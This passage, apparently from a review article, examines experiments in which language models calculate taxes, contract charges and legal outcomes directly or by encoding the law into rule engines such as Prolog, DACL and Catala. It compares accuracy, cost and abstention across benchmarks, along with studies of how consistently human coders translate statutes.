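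When Sadowski and Chudziak asked the same four models to check the facts instead of calculating the tax, the models detected 75% to 83% of the contradictions. Using this check to block answers lowered accuracy on sound cases by at most about five percentage points. Sadowski and Chudziak did not test a rule engine, but one would not automatically solve the problem. Prolog can hold both filing statuses as facts and still compute a figure unless a programmer has written a rule against it. An SMT solver would report the conflict if the encoding makes the two statuses incompatible and the language model passes both statements to the solver.

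### Four commercial contracts

A second experiment from May 2026 supports the hybrid more strongly, but Sójka and Kowalczyk (2026) have a stake in the result because their company, Delos AI, built the system. *Accurate Legal Reasoning at Scale* describes how the system calculates what is due under commercial contracts. A language model translates each contract once into DACL (Deterministic Autonomous Contract Language). Automatic tests then check the translation, and legal engineers must review it. After that, a small model, GPT-5 mini, reads each new event, picks the clause that applies and passes the facts to a rule engine.

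DACL has four building blocks: sequences of steps, if-then conditions, tables of ranges, and pricing formulas. A range table might add a 22% surcharge to a transport bill when diesel costs between $4.10 and $4.199 a gallon. The program rejects tables with overlapping ranges before it runs them. Each clause can include start and end dates for its validity, so an invoice for March uses March's rates even if the parties changed them in April.

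Sójka and Kowalczyk tested the system on four real contracts, each with 100 invented events based on situations from actual use. Programmers calculated the correct answers with code written independently of the DACL version, using legal interpretation from lawyers and other experts. This is a better source of correct answers than the one in SARA+, because an error in the DACL rules would show up as a wrong answer. The competing language models read the whole contract for every event. The table gives the percentage of correct results. "Branches" means the number of distinct conditions and price brackets in the part of the contract tested.

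| Contract | Branches | GPT-5.2, no reasoning | GPT-5.2, medium reasoning | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Gemini 3 Pro | DACL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Energy supply | 1 | 100 | 99 | 100 | 91 | 100 |
| Municipal services | 3 | 36 | 95 | 93 | 96 | 100 |
| Health plan | 5 | 74 | 91 | 73 | 69 | 100 |
| Logistics | 76 | 22 | 46 | 45 | 30 | 98 |
| All four | | 58.0 | 82.8 | 77.8 | 71.5 | 99.5 |

The logistics contract accounts for most of the overall difference. GPT-5.2 with medium reasoning made 54 of its 69 errors on this contract and averaged 95% on the other three. A company whose contracts resemble the energy agreement, where the price is a single formula, would gain no accuracy from encoding them.

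Few of the errors were in arithmetic, where each model made fewer than one on average. A language model classified the errors and attributed 71% of them to using the wrong variable, such as charging a shipment in one weight class at the rate for another. A calculator would therefore not have helped much here, though it might have on SARA. A model could have avoided such errors by first writing out all 76 branches as a program, but it would then have been encoding the contract.

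DACL's two errors also came from the language model. In one, GPT-5 mini chose the wrong clause, and in the other it left out some of the facts. The rule engine worked correctly in both cases. Sójka and Kowalczyk think that stricter checks on what the model sends to the engine would prevent such errors. These checks can easily catch a missing fact, but they may not catch a wrong clause if all the facts it requires are present.

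Several features of the test favoured DACL. The company already handled these contracts in its business, so its staff had reviewed the encodings and had a chance to correct them. GPT-5.2's score on the logistics contract had more than doubled with medium reasoning, but Sójka and Kowalczyk tried no higher setting. They also did not test the competing models with only the clauses relevant to each event, which they concede would have been a stronger comparison. These advantages are unlikely to explain a gap of 98% to 46%, but they could well explain the smaller gaps. Nobody outside the company can repeat the test, because the contracts are confidential.

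The event descriptions also avoided the need to interpret vague terms. In one, a 15-year-old goes to hospital by ambulance and receives "medically necessary" emergency care. An insurer and a family would argue about whether the care was necessary, but here it is given as a fact. Sójka and Kowalczyk acknowledge that DACL can't yet handle defeasible rules or standards such as "reasonable care".

Efficiency may be a better argument for DACL than accuracy. The system used 1.35 million tokens for the 400 events, while GPT-5.2 with medium reasoning used 13.44 million. On the logistics contract, DACL took 27 seconds per event, compared with about 164 for the slower models. In one part of the paper, Sójka and Kowalczyk say it reduced computing costs by over 90%, and in another they say over 95%.

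These savings do not account for the work of encoding and reviewing each contract. Delos AI reports that the system has run for more than a year, on over 150 contracts and about 1,000 billing events a month, or roughly 80 events per contract per year. If a legal engineer spends a day on each contract, that day could easily cost more than the tokens saved. The economics look better for a tax authority, which would apply one set of rules to millions of people, but an error in the encoding would also affect everyone it covered until someone corrected it.

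### Complete tax returns and newer models

The newest models in these two experiments, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro, date from late 2025. No comparable experiment appears to have given a ready-made encoding to the models of late 2026, but those models' scores without an encoding show how much room for improvement remains.

*TaxCalcBench* (Bock, Molisee and colleagues, 2025) tested whether language models could complete US federal tax returns. The researchers work for Column Tax, which makes tax software. They invented 51 taxpayers with fairly simple tax affairs and gave the models all the necessary information in labelled fields. A return counted as correct only if every line that they checked was right. In July 2025 the best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, completed 32% of the returns correctly, or 52% if each line could be up to $5 out.

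Many of the small errors came from calculating the tax directly from the rates, when the official instructions require anyone with a taxable income under $100,000 to use a printed table. For a head of household with a taxable income of $26,000, Claude Opus 4 charged 10% on the first $16,550 and 12% on the rest, which gives $2,789. The table gives $2,792 for every income from $26,000 up to $26,050. The model's arithmetic was correct, and its method was reasonable but not the one the law prescribes.

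Han, Takashima and colleagues (2026), in *Law And Order*, published new scores in October 2026, using returns for the 2025 tax year.

| Model | Correct returns, direct | Correct returns, with web search |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 | 38% | 66% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 40% | 64% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 40% | 48% |
| Kimi K3 | 6% | not reported |

These direct scores are surprisingly close to the best score of July 2025, though the tax year is different. Scores were much higher for individual entries than for complete returns, because one wrong entry makes the whole return wrong. GPT-6 got 83% of entries right without search. Web search raised GPT-6's score by 28 points, which suggests that many of its errors came from missing information, such as current thresholds, more than from faulty deduction. The percentages fit 50 returns rather than the stated 51, so each return counts for two percentage points.

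A conventional tax program should get all of these returns right, partly by definition, because a tax program had verified the expected answers in the original benchmark. Han and colleagues also had GPT-6 write a program from the official forms and instructions. After corrections based on a separate set of returns, the program got every test return right, so the same model did far better by running a finished encoding than by calculating each return itself. Because the facts arrive in labelled fields, the finished program needs no language model. For this narrow job, the evidence favours replacement as well as translation. However, writing such a program by hand is a large undertaking, and Bock and colleagues estimate that companies have built only about a dozen.

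*TaxLab*, a benchmark from Columbia University's DAPLab research group, comes closer to an accountant's work than tests that supply the taxpayer's facts in labelled fields. AI agents fill in a return using official guidance, and can ask a simulated taxpayer, who answers only the question asked, for information missing from the file. Claude Opus 5.5 produced the highest share of returns with no errors in the fields tested, at 64.0%. Claude Fable 5.1 most often got the final outcome of the return right, at 81.8%. The stronger models' mistakes were concentrated in a few areas. For example, Opus 5.5's error rate on the deduction for medical and dental expenses was about five times its average.

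To calculate the correct returns, DAPLab wrote 3,142 executable rules on 63 tax issues, and a certified public accountant checked each rule against its official source. The agents could not use these rules. Giving them access would test the translation design on current models, including on noticing that a fact is missing and asking the taxpayer for it, a task that SARA leaves out.

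## Experiments in which the model encodes the rules itself

For most laws, no expert has written and checked an encoding. A hybrid system for such a law needs the language model to encode the rules as well as the facts, so the model can misread the law as well as the case. The model can write only the rules that each case needs, or encode the whole law once and let the rule engine apply it to every case.

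### A hundred tax bills with a price on each mistake

In *Language Models and Logic Programs for Trustworthy Tax Reasoning*, Jurayj, Holzenberger and Van Durme had nine language models calculate the 100 tax bills in SARA. In the first set-up, the model received the statutes and the case in plain text and answered directly. In the second, a hybrid, it received the same text but had to write a complete Prolog program containing the relevant rules and the facts. A program that crashed or ran for more than ten seconds counted as an abstention. In the third, the model could use the experts' Prolog version of the statutes and wrote only the facts, with five similar cases and their hand-made translations as examples. An answer counted as correct only if it matched the true tax bill to the nearest dollar.

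Jurayj and colleagues also estimated what each system would cost an organisation that had to pay for its mistakes. They averaged these amounts over the 100 cases:

| Outcome | Cost |
|---|---|
| Answer too high | The whole overstatement |
| Answer too low by more than $5,000 and by more than 10% of the true tax | 20% of the understatement |
| Abstention | $270 |
| Correct answer, or a smaller understatement | $0 |

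The 20% is the penalty in US law for a substantial understatement, and $270 is what the average American spends on filing a tax return. The formula assigns a much higher cost to answers that are too high than to answers that are too low. If Alice owes $6,621, an answer of $7,621 costs $1,000, while an answer of $1,700 costs nothing. A system that never answers costs $270 per case.

The table shows three of the models without the experts' rules. In the rows marked "two direct answers", the system accepted an answer only if the model gave it twice, and otherwise abstained.

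| Model | Method | Correct | Wrong | Abstained | Cost per case | Part due to abstentions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | Direct | 56 | 44 | 0 | $6,432 | $0 |
| o3 | Prolog | 75 | 15 | 10 | $47 | $27 |
| o3 | Two direct answers | 41 | 17 | 42 | $3,472 | $113 |
| GPT-5 | Direct | 76 | 24 | 0 | $299 | $0 |
| GPT-5 | Prolog | 53 | 13 | 34 | $123 | $92 |
| GPT-5 | Two direct answers | 73 | 9 | 18 | $219 | $49 |
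| DeepSeek-R1 | Direct | 74 | 26 | 0 | $304 | $0 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | Prolog | 38 | 10 | 52 | $250 | $140 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | Two direct answers | 66 | 12 | 22 | $94 | $59 |

With Prolog, o3 answered 19 more cases correctly, and the cost per case fell from $6,432 to $47, including $27 from the ten abstentions. The 15 remaining wrong answers cost about $136 each, compared with about $14,600 for each wrong answer when o3 answered directly. If those 15 errors had been as large as the direct ones, the system would still have cost more than $2,000 per case.

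But o3's starting figure of $6,432 is unusual. GPT-4.1 got 52 direct answers wrong, eight more than o3, and cost only $533 per case. A few very large errors must explain o3's figure, and o3 tended to repeat them, since asking it twice still left a cost of $3,472. Such errors are possible because SARA's invented taxpayers are rich. A system that always answers $0 would cost $16,227 per case, which implies an average tax bill of at least $81,000.

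With Prolog, GPT-5 got 23 fewer answers right, but its cost fell from $299 to $123. Abstentions account for three-quarters of the $123. The saving is uncertain because the 90% confidence interval for the $299 is ±$288. For DeepSeek-R1, using Prolog was only $20 cheaper than never answering. Requiring two direct answers to agree cost $94 and needed no rule engine.

Two smaller models, each with 70 billion parameters, got only three correct answers between them with Prolog. One of them, Llama 3.3, also gave 43 wrong answers, at an average cost of $252,028 per case. If a model encodes a rule badly, the program can produce an absurd tax bill unless someone adds a check on the result.

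With the experts' encoded statutes and the five examples, GPT-5 got 86 answers right and nine wrong, and abstained five times. Its cost was $15.78, the lowest in the study. In their discussion, Jurayj and colleagues attribute this figure to a system that required two programs to agree, but in their table it belongs to a single program, and the figure for the agreeing pair is $29.28. GPT-4.1 improved from 39 correct answers to 87, and o3 from 75 to 81. Encoding the statute was therefore a large part of the difficulty for GPT-5 and GPT-4.1, though the examples probably also helped.

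The two jobs also suited different models. The reasoning models, which developers train to work through a problem at length, were better at writing complete programs. o3 beat GPT-4.1 by 75 to 39, and DeepSeek-R1 beat DeepSeek-V3 by 38 to 11. When the models only had to put facts into the experts' format, GPT-4.1 beat o3 by 87 to 81, and V3 beat R1 by 78 to 40. The best model for drafting the rules may therefore not be the best one for reading the cases.

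### Baggage fees, evictions and immigration appeals

*DEONTICBENCH* (Dou, Brena and colleagues, 2026) extended the comparison beyond tax. Its benchmark has 6,232 tasks: SARA's 376 cases, 300 questions about airline baggage fees, 5,314 yes-or-no questions about housing law in American states, and 242 immigration appeals whose outcome the model must predict.

The fields differ in how much interpretation they need. In one airline case, Linda flies business class from Charlotte to Phoenix with four heavy suitcases, two of which travel free. The program has to try each choice of two free bags and keep the cheapest. The total is $1,166, which includes $186 for the ticket, $350 for the third and fourth bags and $630 in surcharges for size and weight. All of this follows from the airline's fee schedule. In one immigration case, someone who had posted a bond for a foreign national failed to produce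 that person when the authorities asked. The outcome depends on whether the violation was "substantial", which depends on matters such as good faith. The word "substantial" has an open texture, so the model itself has to judge whether it applies.

Dou and colleagues tested three methods: direct answering, writing a Prolog program without examples, and writing one after seeing worked examples. They report results only for hard subsets totalling 251 tasks. To find these, they had o3, GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 each write two Prolog programs per task. A task became a candidate if at least one program failed, and people then removed the unclear ones. This selection puts Prolog at a disadvantage because it favours tasks on which Prolog programs had failed, with no similar filter for direct answers. Counting every abstention as a wrong answer adds to the disadvantage.

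The next table gives the scores of three models. The rows for tax amounts and airline fees show the percentage of correct answers. The other rows show macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for the two possible answers, on a scale of 0 to 100. Guessing would score about 50 on those rows if both answers were equally common.

| Field (number of hard tasks) | Model | Direct | Prolog, no examples | Prolog, with examples |
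|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tax amounts (35) | o3 | 34 | 44 | 15 |
| | GPT-5.1 | 16 | 44 | 33 |
| | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 41 | 22 | 22 |
| Airline fees (80) | o3 | 38 | 19 | 91 |
| | GPT-5.1 | 28 | 40 | 52 |
| | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 6 | 6 | 86 |
| Tax, yes/no (30) | o3 | 60 | 32 | 30 |
| | GPT-5.1 | 54 | 20 | 29 |
| | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 70 | 44 | 29 |
| Immigration (28) | o3 | 53 | 49 | 49 |
| | GPT-5.1 | 72 | 66 | 61 |
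| | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 7 | 63 | 63 |
| Housing (78) | o3 | 21 | 40 | 43 |
| | GPT-5.1 | 18 | 41 | 47 |
| | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 32 | 45 | 43 |

Most of these scores are very uncertain because there were so few tasks. On tax amounts, o3 scored 44% with Prolog (95% interval 29% to 60%) and 34% without it (20% to 49%). The differences for o3 on the airline tasks and for Claude Sonnet 4.5 on the yes-or-no tax questions are among the few large enough to trust.

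When o3 had worked examples, it got 91% of the airline fee cases right with Prolog and 38% without it. When it had no examples, it got 19% right with Prolog, about half its score without Prolog. The fee schedule is the same in every airline case, so a worked example already contains much of the encoding that the model is supposed to write. The 91% is therefore weak evidence that o3 can encode a fee schedule by itself, and is more comparable to the results with ready-made rules.

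On the yes-or-no tax questions, Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 70 when it answered directly and 29 when it used Prolog with examples. The selection of questions put Prolog at a disadvantage, but this probably explains only part of the gap. Kordjamshidi and colleagues used expert rules and the full set of questions, and still found that direct answering did better, though by a smaller margin.

The housing scores do not show that Prolog improved legal reasoning, although all eight models in the main comparison did better with it than without it. None reached 50, and scores near 20 without Prolog mean that the models usually gave the opposite of the official answer. The questions may contain traps that catch every model, or some of the official answers may be wrong. In either case, a method that only made the answers more random would also raise a score of 20 towards 50. Claude's score of 7 on immigration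 is probably an artefact of the scoring program, which marks unreadable answers wrong.

### Where the programs went wrong

Dou and colleagues also examined the hard tasks that o3, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 failed on every attempt with Prolog. In housing, the models chose or applied the wrong rule in 97% of these failures with examples and 94% without. In tax calculations without examples, 52% of the failures came from wrong facts, such as the wrong filing status, and 35% from the wrong rule.

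Most airline failures were numerical, including all of those with examples. Prolog does the arithmetic, but the numerical category also covers thresholds and the choice of free bags, and the model has to write the formulas for all of these. Prolog will add the surcharges correctly, but it won't detect that the program has tried only one pair of free bags.

A correct answer does not show that the encoding is right either. The benchmark includes a reference program, written by o3, for every task. Dou and colleagues kept a program if it ran and gave the official answer, and people checked only a sample. One question asks whether Michigan's municipal courts are the first to hear eviction cases. The official answer is yes, but the statute gives them this role only in districts where the district court is not operating. The clause that produces the answer omits this condition and checks only that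 some statute gives a municipal court jurisdiction over such proceedings. A program for a particular tenant in Detroit would need the missing condition.

Artificial puzzles avoid most of these problems because their sentences are already rules. In *PrologMCP* (2026), models that translated such puzzles into Prolog stayed almost perfect on a difficult subset, while reasoning models that answered directly dropped to about 95%. The puzzles gave "not" an unusual meaning, which the models reasoning in ordinary language sometimes failed to follow. Statutes also give words unusual meanings, but they rarely set out their logic so plainly.

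### Search and Python without a rule engine

When models answer DeonticBench questions directly, they are handicapped by having no calculator, as in the experiments with ready-made rules. Dou, Jurayj and colleagues (2026) removed this handicap in *DAR*. They put the statute in a file and let the model search it, run Python and revise its work before submitting an answer, but did not require it to write Prolog.

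On the 35 hard tax calculations, GPT-5.2 rose from 30% to 60% and Claude Sonnet 4.5 from 36% to 54%. In the earlier study, GPT-5.2-Codex had the best score with Prolog on the same tasks, at 46%. With only 35 tasks, the 14-point difference between the best scores could be chance, but the result is no evidence that a strong model needs a rule engine to do well on these tasks. A Python calculation is also a kind of encoding, but it may cover only the sums and leave the choice of rules in the model's prose. In that case, an auditor could check the sums but would have no trace of the whole argument.

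The tools made weaker models worse. Qwen3.5-35B fell from 34% to 11% on the same calculations, and all the open models fell almost to zero on airline fees. Some of them used about four times as many tokens as the stronger models. The ten-minute limit may explain part of the drop, since unfinished answers counted as wrong. The two GPT models ran without extended reasoning, so the experiment does not show how much the tools would help a model that reasons at length.

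### Encoding a law once

An agency would normally want to encode the law in one program that its lawyers could correct and reuse, rather than encode it again for every claimant. Researchers have begun to test whether models can draft such a program.

An early attempt, *Large Language Models for Executable Tax Code Generation* (2024), used Catala, a programming language for legislation. Documentation and better prompts made more of the programs compile, but the models still had trouble with tax provisions whose meaning depends on context. Lorenzo, Pietromatera and Holzenberger (2025), in *Translating Tax Law to Code with LLMs*, built a larger test from 591 French provisions on taxes, benefits and inheritance that lawyers and programmers had already translated into Catala. Translating a section by hand takes hours, and the French tax code runs to about 3,500 pages, so even a rough draft could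 be useful.

Without examples, GPT-4.1 wrote grammatically valid Catala for 2% of the test provisions. With 16 examples, it did so for 89%, and a smaller model that Lorenzo and colleagues had trained on Catala reached 93%. Each model received the definitions of the legal concepts in Catala, so part of the encoding was already done.

These scores measure grammar and similarity to the human version, not whether the program computes the right benefit. In one sample, the model wrote that a period ends "on or before 30 April 2023" where the human version had "before 1 May 2023". The similarity score fell even though the two phrases mean the same thing. In another, the human version applied an amount of €8,181 in the housing benefit until 1 October 2023, but the model's version applied it until the end of December. The two versions look almost the same, but the model's version would use the wrong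 amount for three months. In a third sample, the model left out an exception beginning with "except" and added a date condition that is not in the text.

Some dates did not appear in the provision, so the model could not have found them by reading more carefully. Lorenzo and colleagues think the drafts could help the lawyers and programmers who write Catala, but they do not claim that the code is usable as it stands. They leave the question of how much time a draft would save to future work.

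*From Legal Text to Executable Decision Models* (2026) uses a test closer to an agency's needs. Language models generate executable decision models for provisions of the Dutch Environment and Planning Act that people have already encoded this way. The paper compares the structure of the two versions and runs both to see whether they reach the same outcomes. Running them would expose the French error about the end date if the test included a claim from November. A trial inside an agency would also have to count the hours officials spend correcting the generated draft, since reviewing someone else's encoding can take nearly as long as writing one.

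Newer models do much better when they start from tax forms. In the experiment that produced GPT-6's flawless tax program, Han and colleagues also had other models encode the forms. The models corrected their drafts using sample returns that gave the right value for each line. Han and colleagues compared a method in which the model could revise the whole program with one in which it rewrote only the lines whose values were wrong. The table shows the percentage of complete 2025 returns that each program got right.

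| Model | First draft | Whole program revised | Wrong lines rewritten |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 | 95 | 100 | 100 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 52.5 | 95 | 85 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 55 | 92.5 | 72.5 |
| Kimi K3 | 62.5 | 95 | 85 |
| GPT-5.5 | 17.5 | 37.5 | 95 |

GPT-6's first draft of the program was far more accurate than its direct answers, which were right 66% of the time even with web search. Claude Opus 5.5's first draft scored 52.5%, below the 64% it got by answering directly with search, and its program did better only after corrections. These comparisons are approximate because the two methods seem to have been tested on different numbers of returns. The programs' scores move in steps of 2.5 points, which suggests 40 returns, while the direct scores are consistent with 50.

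Most of the models therefore needed the sample returns as much as the instructions. Those returns came from human-written tax software. A country encoding a new benefit has no such software, so its officials would have to work out the examples by hand.

A perfect score also leaves much of the program untested. The sample returns used for correction reached 93% of the lines but only 44% of the branches (the alternative paths a calculation can take). The final test returns reached 73% of the branches. Han and colleagues also compared 50 of Opus 5.5's lines with the reference program. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, proved that 43 were equivalent for every input and found inputs that gave different results for the other seven. Opus was wrong in six of these, and the reference program was wrong in the seventh, where it used $400,000 for certain widowed taxpayers instead of the $200,000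 in the instructions.

Tax forms are easier to encode than statutes because officials have already interpreted the law and broken it into steps. In *Grading Executable Legal Rules Against Independent Records*, Bae (2026) instead used legislation and a question whose answer depends on the date. Four models wrote programs to decide whether a Korean company counted as a small or medium-sized enterprise in a given year. The relevant rules are in a statute, a decree, its annexes and transitional provisions. One transitional provision let companies that qualified under the old rules keep their status until 31 March 2018.

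Bae graded the programs against a program he had written and against the status that listed companies gave in their annual reports. When Gemini 3.8 Flash received exactly the provisions it needed, its programs agreed with Bae's in 98.9% of cases but with the companies in only 89.0%. Bae's program agreed with the companies in 89.1%. The model had encoded the law about as well as Bae had, and a comparison with his program alone would have made both look better than they were. Not all of the remaining 11% is error in the programs, since companies can misjudge their own status. Bae's program also omits the rules on ownership, which exclude some companies that belong to larger groups.

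Gemini's programs agreed with the companies 86.6% of the time even without any legal text, so the average shows little of the effect of giving the model the law. The effect is clearer for companies under the transitional provision. For 2015, Claude Opus 5.5's programs matched 94% of these companies' reports when the model had received that provision, but only 35% when it had received just the main provisions in force on the date. Across all four models, however, no way of selecting the law was consistently better, partly because some models reached the same result through a different provision.

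### How much of the benefit is abstention

In the tax cases that models encoded one at a time, only o3, of the nine models tested, got more answers right by writing Prolog than by answering directly. It gave 29 fewer wrong answers, 19 more correct ones and ten abstentions, so about two-thirds of the drop in wrong answers came from more correct answers. The other eight models got fewer answers right with Prolog, and any saving came from abstentions or smaller errors.

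Abstentions are most useful when they remove wrong answers and keep correct ones. GPT-5's failed Prolog programs did this only slightly better than chance. They left 53 correct answers and 13 wrong, while deleting 34 of its 100 direct answers at random would leave about 50 correct and 16 wrong. Accepting only direct answers that GPT-5 gave twice worked better, leaving 73 correct and nine wrong, compared with about 62 and 20 if the same number were deleted at random. DeepSeek-R1 shows the same pattern. A program can fail because of a misplaced bracket, which has little to do with how hard the legal question was, whereas two different answers to the same question are a sign that the model is unsure.

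GPT-5's errors were still smaller with Prolog than with repeated direct answers. The nine wrong answers that GPT-5 gave twice cost about $1,900 each, and the 13 from Prolog cost about $240 each. Whether the smaller errors justify 34 abstentions depends on what happens to the people who get no answer. By the formula, GPT-5's Prolog system is cheaper than its direct answers if an abstention costs less than about $790. That is plausible for a taxpayer who can go to an accountant, but an agency whose caseworkers have a long queue would have to use its own figure.

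DeonticBench gives no credit for abstaining, so o3's gain on airline fees is a gain in accuracy, though the examples supplied much of the encoding. Han and colleagues' results are also about accuracy. When a model encodes a law once, a program that fails to run only means the model has to try again, because nobody has relied on the program yet. The dangerous errors are in programs that run. GPT-5.5's program for the 2024 tax forms had an error in line 35a of Form 1040, which calculates the refund, and it gave the wrong amount for every taxpayer in the test who was due a refund.

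## Whether different translators turn one text into the same rules

Han and colleagues could check their programs against existing tax software. For most laws, the only way to check an encoding is to compare it with the text or with another encoding of the same text. Researchers have made such comparisons with students, legally trained coders and language models.

### Fifty-two programs for one speed limit

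Programmers given the same speed limits can write software that issues very different numbers of tickets, even though applying a limit seems to require only comparing two numbers. In *Do Robots Dream of Electric Laws?* (2013), Lisa Shay, Woodrow Hartzog and two colleagues had 52 programmers write software that issues speeding tickets. The programmers were third-year computer science students at West Point, the US military academy, and had two weeks, according to Ars Technica's *Four academics conduct an “experiment in the law as algorithm”* (2013). They worked without collaborating, from the same list of speed limits and the same speeds, which a Toyota Prius's on-board computer had recorded on a commute. Practical Ethics' *Strict-ish liability?* reports that for this one drive of about an hour, the programs issued anything from no tickets to one for every sensor reading above the limit.

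The students had to decide what counts as one offence. An officer with a speed gun seldom faces this question, but a sensor takes readings continuously. Suppose it takes one reading per second, and the driver does 57 miles an hour in a 55 zone for three minutes. A program issues 180 tickets if it treats every reading as an offence, one if it treats the whole stretch as a single offence, and none if it tolerates an extra five miles an hour. All three versions compare the speed with the limit correctly. There is a reasonable case for some tolerance, since hills pushed the car over the limit even when the cruise control was set to it.

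The students' instructions also differed, which probably accounts for some of the spread, so the full range may overstate how much programmers with identical instructions would disagree. One group had to implement the letter of the law, and its programs in particular issued far more tickets than a police officer would. Another group received a detailed specification that a computer scientist and an attorney had reviewed. Robohub's *We Robot Conference* (2013) reports that when the researchers asked the students whether they would drive on roads policed by their own programs, all but one said no, and that student said she would if she could write in a secret exception for herself.

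### Three encodings of a copyright act

Witt and colleagues (2023), in *Encoding legislation*, gave three legally trained research assistants the same sections of Australia's Copyright Act to encode in Turnip, a language based on defeasible logic with duties and permissions. A Turnip programmer defines terms, most of which are either true or false, and then combines them into rules. In the first week the assistants worked separately, for up to 7.5 hours, on the exceptions that let people use works for research, criticism, parody or news. In the second week they met for two hours to agree on the main terms before encoding other sections.

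Witt and colleagues measured the similarity of two encodings by dividing the number of terms they shared by the average number of terms in the two, and did the same for rules. The first two assistants defined 60 and 47 terms in the first week, so their similarity of 11.5% means they had about six in common. The researchers then standardised names and tenses in the encodings and repaired rules that would not run. The table gives the average for the three pairs.

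| | Week 1 | Week 2, after the meeting |
|---|---|---|
| Terms | 4.3% | 57.6% |
| Terms, cleaned up | 39.6% | 84.9% |
| Rules | 0% | 1.0% |
| Rules, cleaned up | 16.9% | 38.7% |

The encodings that scored 0% could still give the same results, because the measure compares wording and ignores outcomes. For example, one assistant might write "if A or B, then C" as a single rule, while another writes "if A, then C" and "if B, then C" as two. These encodings always give the same results but share no rule. The effect of the clean-up shows that much of the first week's disagreement was over names. The benefit of the meeting is also uncertain, since the second week's sections may have been easier to name consistently.

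Some of the differences affect what the program concludes. The Act lists matters to which regard "shall" be had when deciding whether a use is fair. One of the three assistants did not encode these as duties, so that assistant's program would not flag a decision-maker who ignored one of them. In another section, the owner of a literary work "other than a computer program" has an exclusive right to rent out certain recordings of it. One assistant wrote "not a computer program" as a condition, while a second wrote a general rule and a separate exception for computer programs. Witt and colleagues consider both technically sound. But in defeasible logic, a condition counts only once someone has established it. If nobody has recorded whether the work is a computer program, the owner has the right under the second version but not the first.

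### Bankruptcy tools built with and without a lawyer

Escher, Bilik and colleagues (2024), in *Code-ifying the Law*, recorded 15 teams as they built a tool that tells people which debts bankruptcy will not cancel. Nine teams consisted of one or two computer scientists, all advanced students or recent graduates with some industry experience. The other six paired a computer scientist with a law student. They worked from an excerpt of the US Bankruptcy Code that covers debts from fraud and similar wrongs, domestic support such as child maintenance, and money received for education unless repaying it would cause "undue hardship". In Prolog the excerpt is roughly:

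```
not_cancelled(D) :- fraud(D).
not_cancelled(D) :- domestic_support(D).
not_cancelled(D) :- education(D), \+ undue_hardship(D).
```

D is a debt, so someone who owes child support and a student loan needs a separate answer for each. No court disputes this, but only two of the 15 tools handled it correctly. One came from a team with a law student and the other from a team without one.

Some programmers thought that anyone who had ever paid child support was ineligible for bankruptcy. Their tools ended the questions once a user reported having paid it, so they never mentioned possible relief from a student loan. Several teams thought the excerpt contained a loophole that would let a fraudster escape old debts by taking out a student loan. One pair remarked that this didn't seem right but seemed to be what the text meant. The computer scientists typically spent about seven minutes researching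 the law online, compared with about 31 for the law students.

The law students mostly understood the excerpt, and the mistakes arose when they explained it to their programming partners. Most wrote an outline of questions for their partner to program. These outlines often left out what should happen after a "yes", or what to tell people with more than one kind of debt, so the programmer guessed. When one law student noticed the tool jumping to the wrong question, the programmer replied that any problem must be in the outline, and the team didn't fix it. In half of the mixed teams, the law student took no part in testing. In the mixed team that succeeded, the law student asked what each file of the program did and eventually wrote the instructions as if-else statements.

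Having a law student on the team made a clearer difference to "undue hardship", a phrase open to interpretation. None of the nine teams without a law student recognised it as ambiguous. Six left the user to interpret it, two borrowed an unrelated legal definition, and one omitted it, so its tool treated all student debt as impossible to cancel. Five of the six mixed teams based their questions on the tests that courts apply, but made them stricter than the law requires. The sixth referred the question to an outside attorney.

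The teams had at most five hours, and needed about three on average, including a warm-up exercise. Escher and colleagues compare these conditions to legal hackathons and small nonprofits, and warn against applying the results to companies with large budgets and years of experience. The difference between one success in six and one in nine is also almost no evidence about whether lawyers reduce structural errors. These limitations less easily explain where the errors occurred. Legal theorists mostly expect trouble from vague words, but 13 tools failed on a point that is not vague, and the participants did not recognise the errors.

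### Contract clauses relabelled by strict entailment

Language models may make fewer coding slips than people. Yu and Thompson (2026), in *Preservation and loss of algorithmic structure in experimental diffusion of joint-action norms*, compared programs that people and a model wrote to encode plain-language messages from a game. One person meant to make two players take turns choosing the cheapest spot, but forgot to make the choice depend on the round. Yu and Thompson found no such slips in the model's programs. However, the messages were not law, and code without slips can still contain more than the text supports.

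Wang, Wong-Toropainen and colleagues (2026), in *Know Your Limits*, tested models on clauses from real non-disclosure agreements. They started from ContractNLI, a dataset that pairs such clauses with statements and labels each statement as entailed, contradicted or neutral. The original labels reflect how a reader would interpret the contract. Wang and colleagues replaced them with stricter ones. For a clause P and a statement H:

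- H is entailed if P ∧ ¬H is unsatisfiable.
- H is contradicted if P ∧ H is unsatisfiable.
- H is neutral otherwise.

This moved 71 statements from "entailed" to "neutral" and 18 from "contradicted" to "neutral", and changed 20 other labels. The paper's text gives the number of relabelled examples as 400, but the totals in its table (153 entailed, 52 contradicted and 295 neutral) add up to 500. The larger figure is probably right. Wang and colleagues added variants with the missing assumption written in, which brought the set to 610, and they report that always answering "neutral" would score 48%, which matches 295 out of 610. If the total was 500, then 210 statements were originally labelled as entailed, and about a third of them lost that label.

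One clause, for example, lets the recipient use confidential information only for the purpose for which it was disclosed. The statement is that the recipient may not use it for purposes other than those stated in the agreement. Most readers would agree, but the statement follows from the clause only if the agreement states the purpose of the disclosure. The parties might have settled the purpose by telephone instead.

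Other labels are more debatable. One clause covers all information "regardless of the way or form in which it is disclosed". Wang and colleagues label as neutral the statement that this may include information conveyed verbally, though speech is plainly a way of disclosing something. Yet they label a duty to return or destroy everything as contradicting a permission to keep some of it, although in first-order logic this contradiction requires a further rule connecting duties with permissions. The two annotators agreed on 81% of the labels, and a logician settled the rest. Their agreement is κ = 0.627 when corrected for chance with the formula that Kordjamshidi and colleagues used for contamination, which implies that chance alone would have produced agreement about 49% of the time. The annotators mostly disagreed about whether a statement was entailed or neutral, so even people trained in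 formal reasoning could not always tell whether a statement followed from the text alone or depended on their own assumptions.

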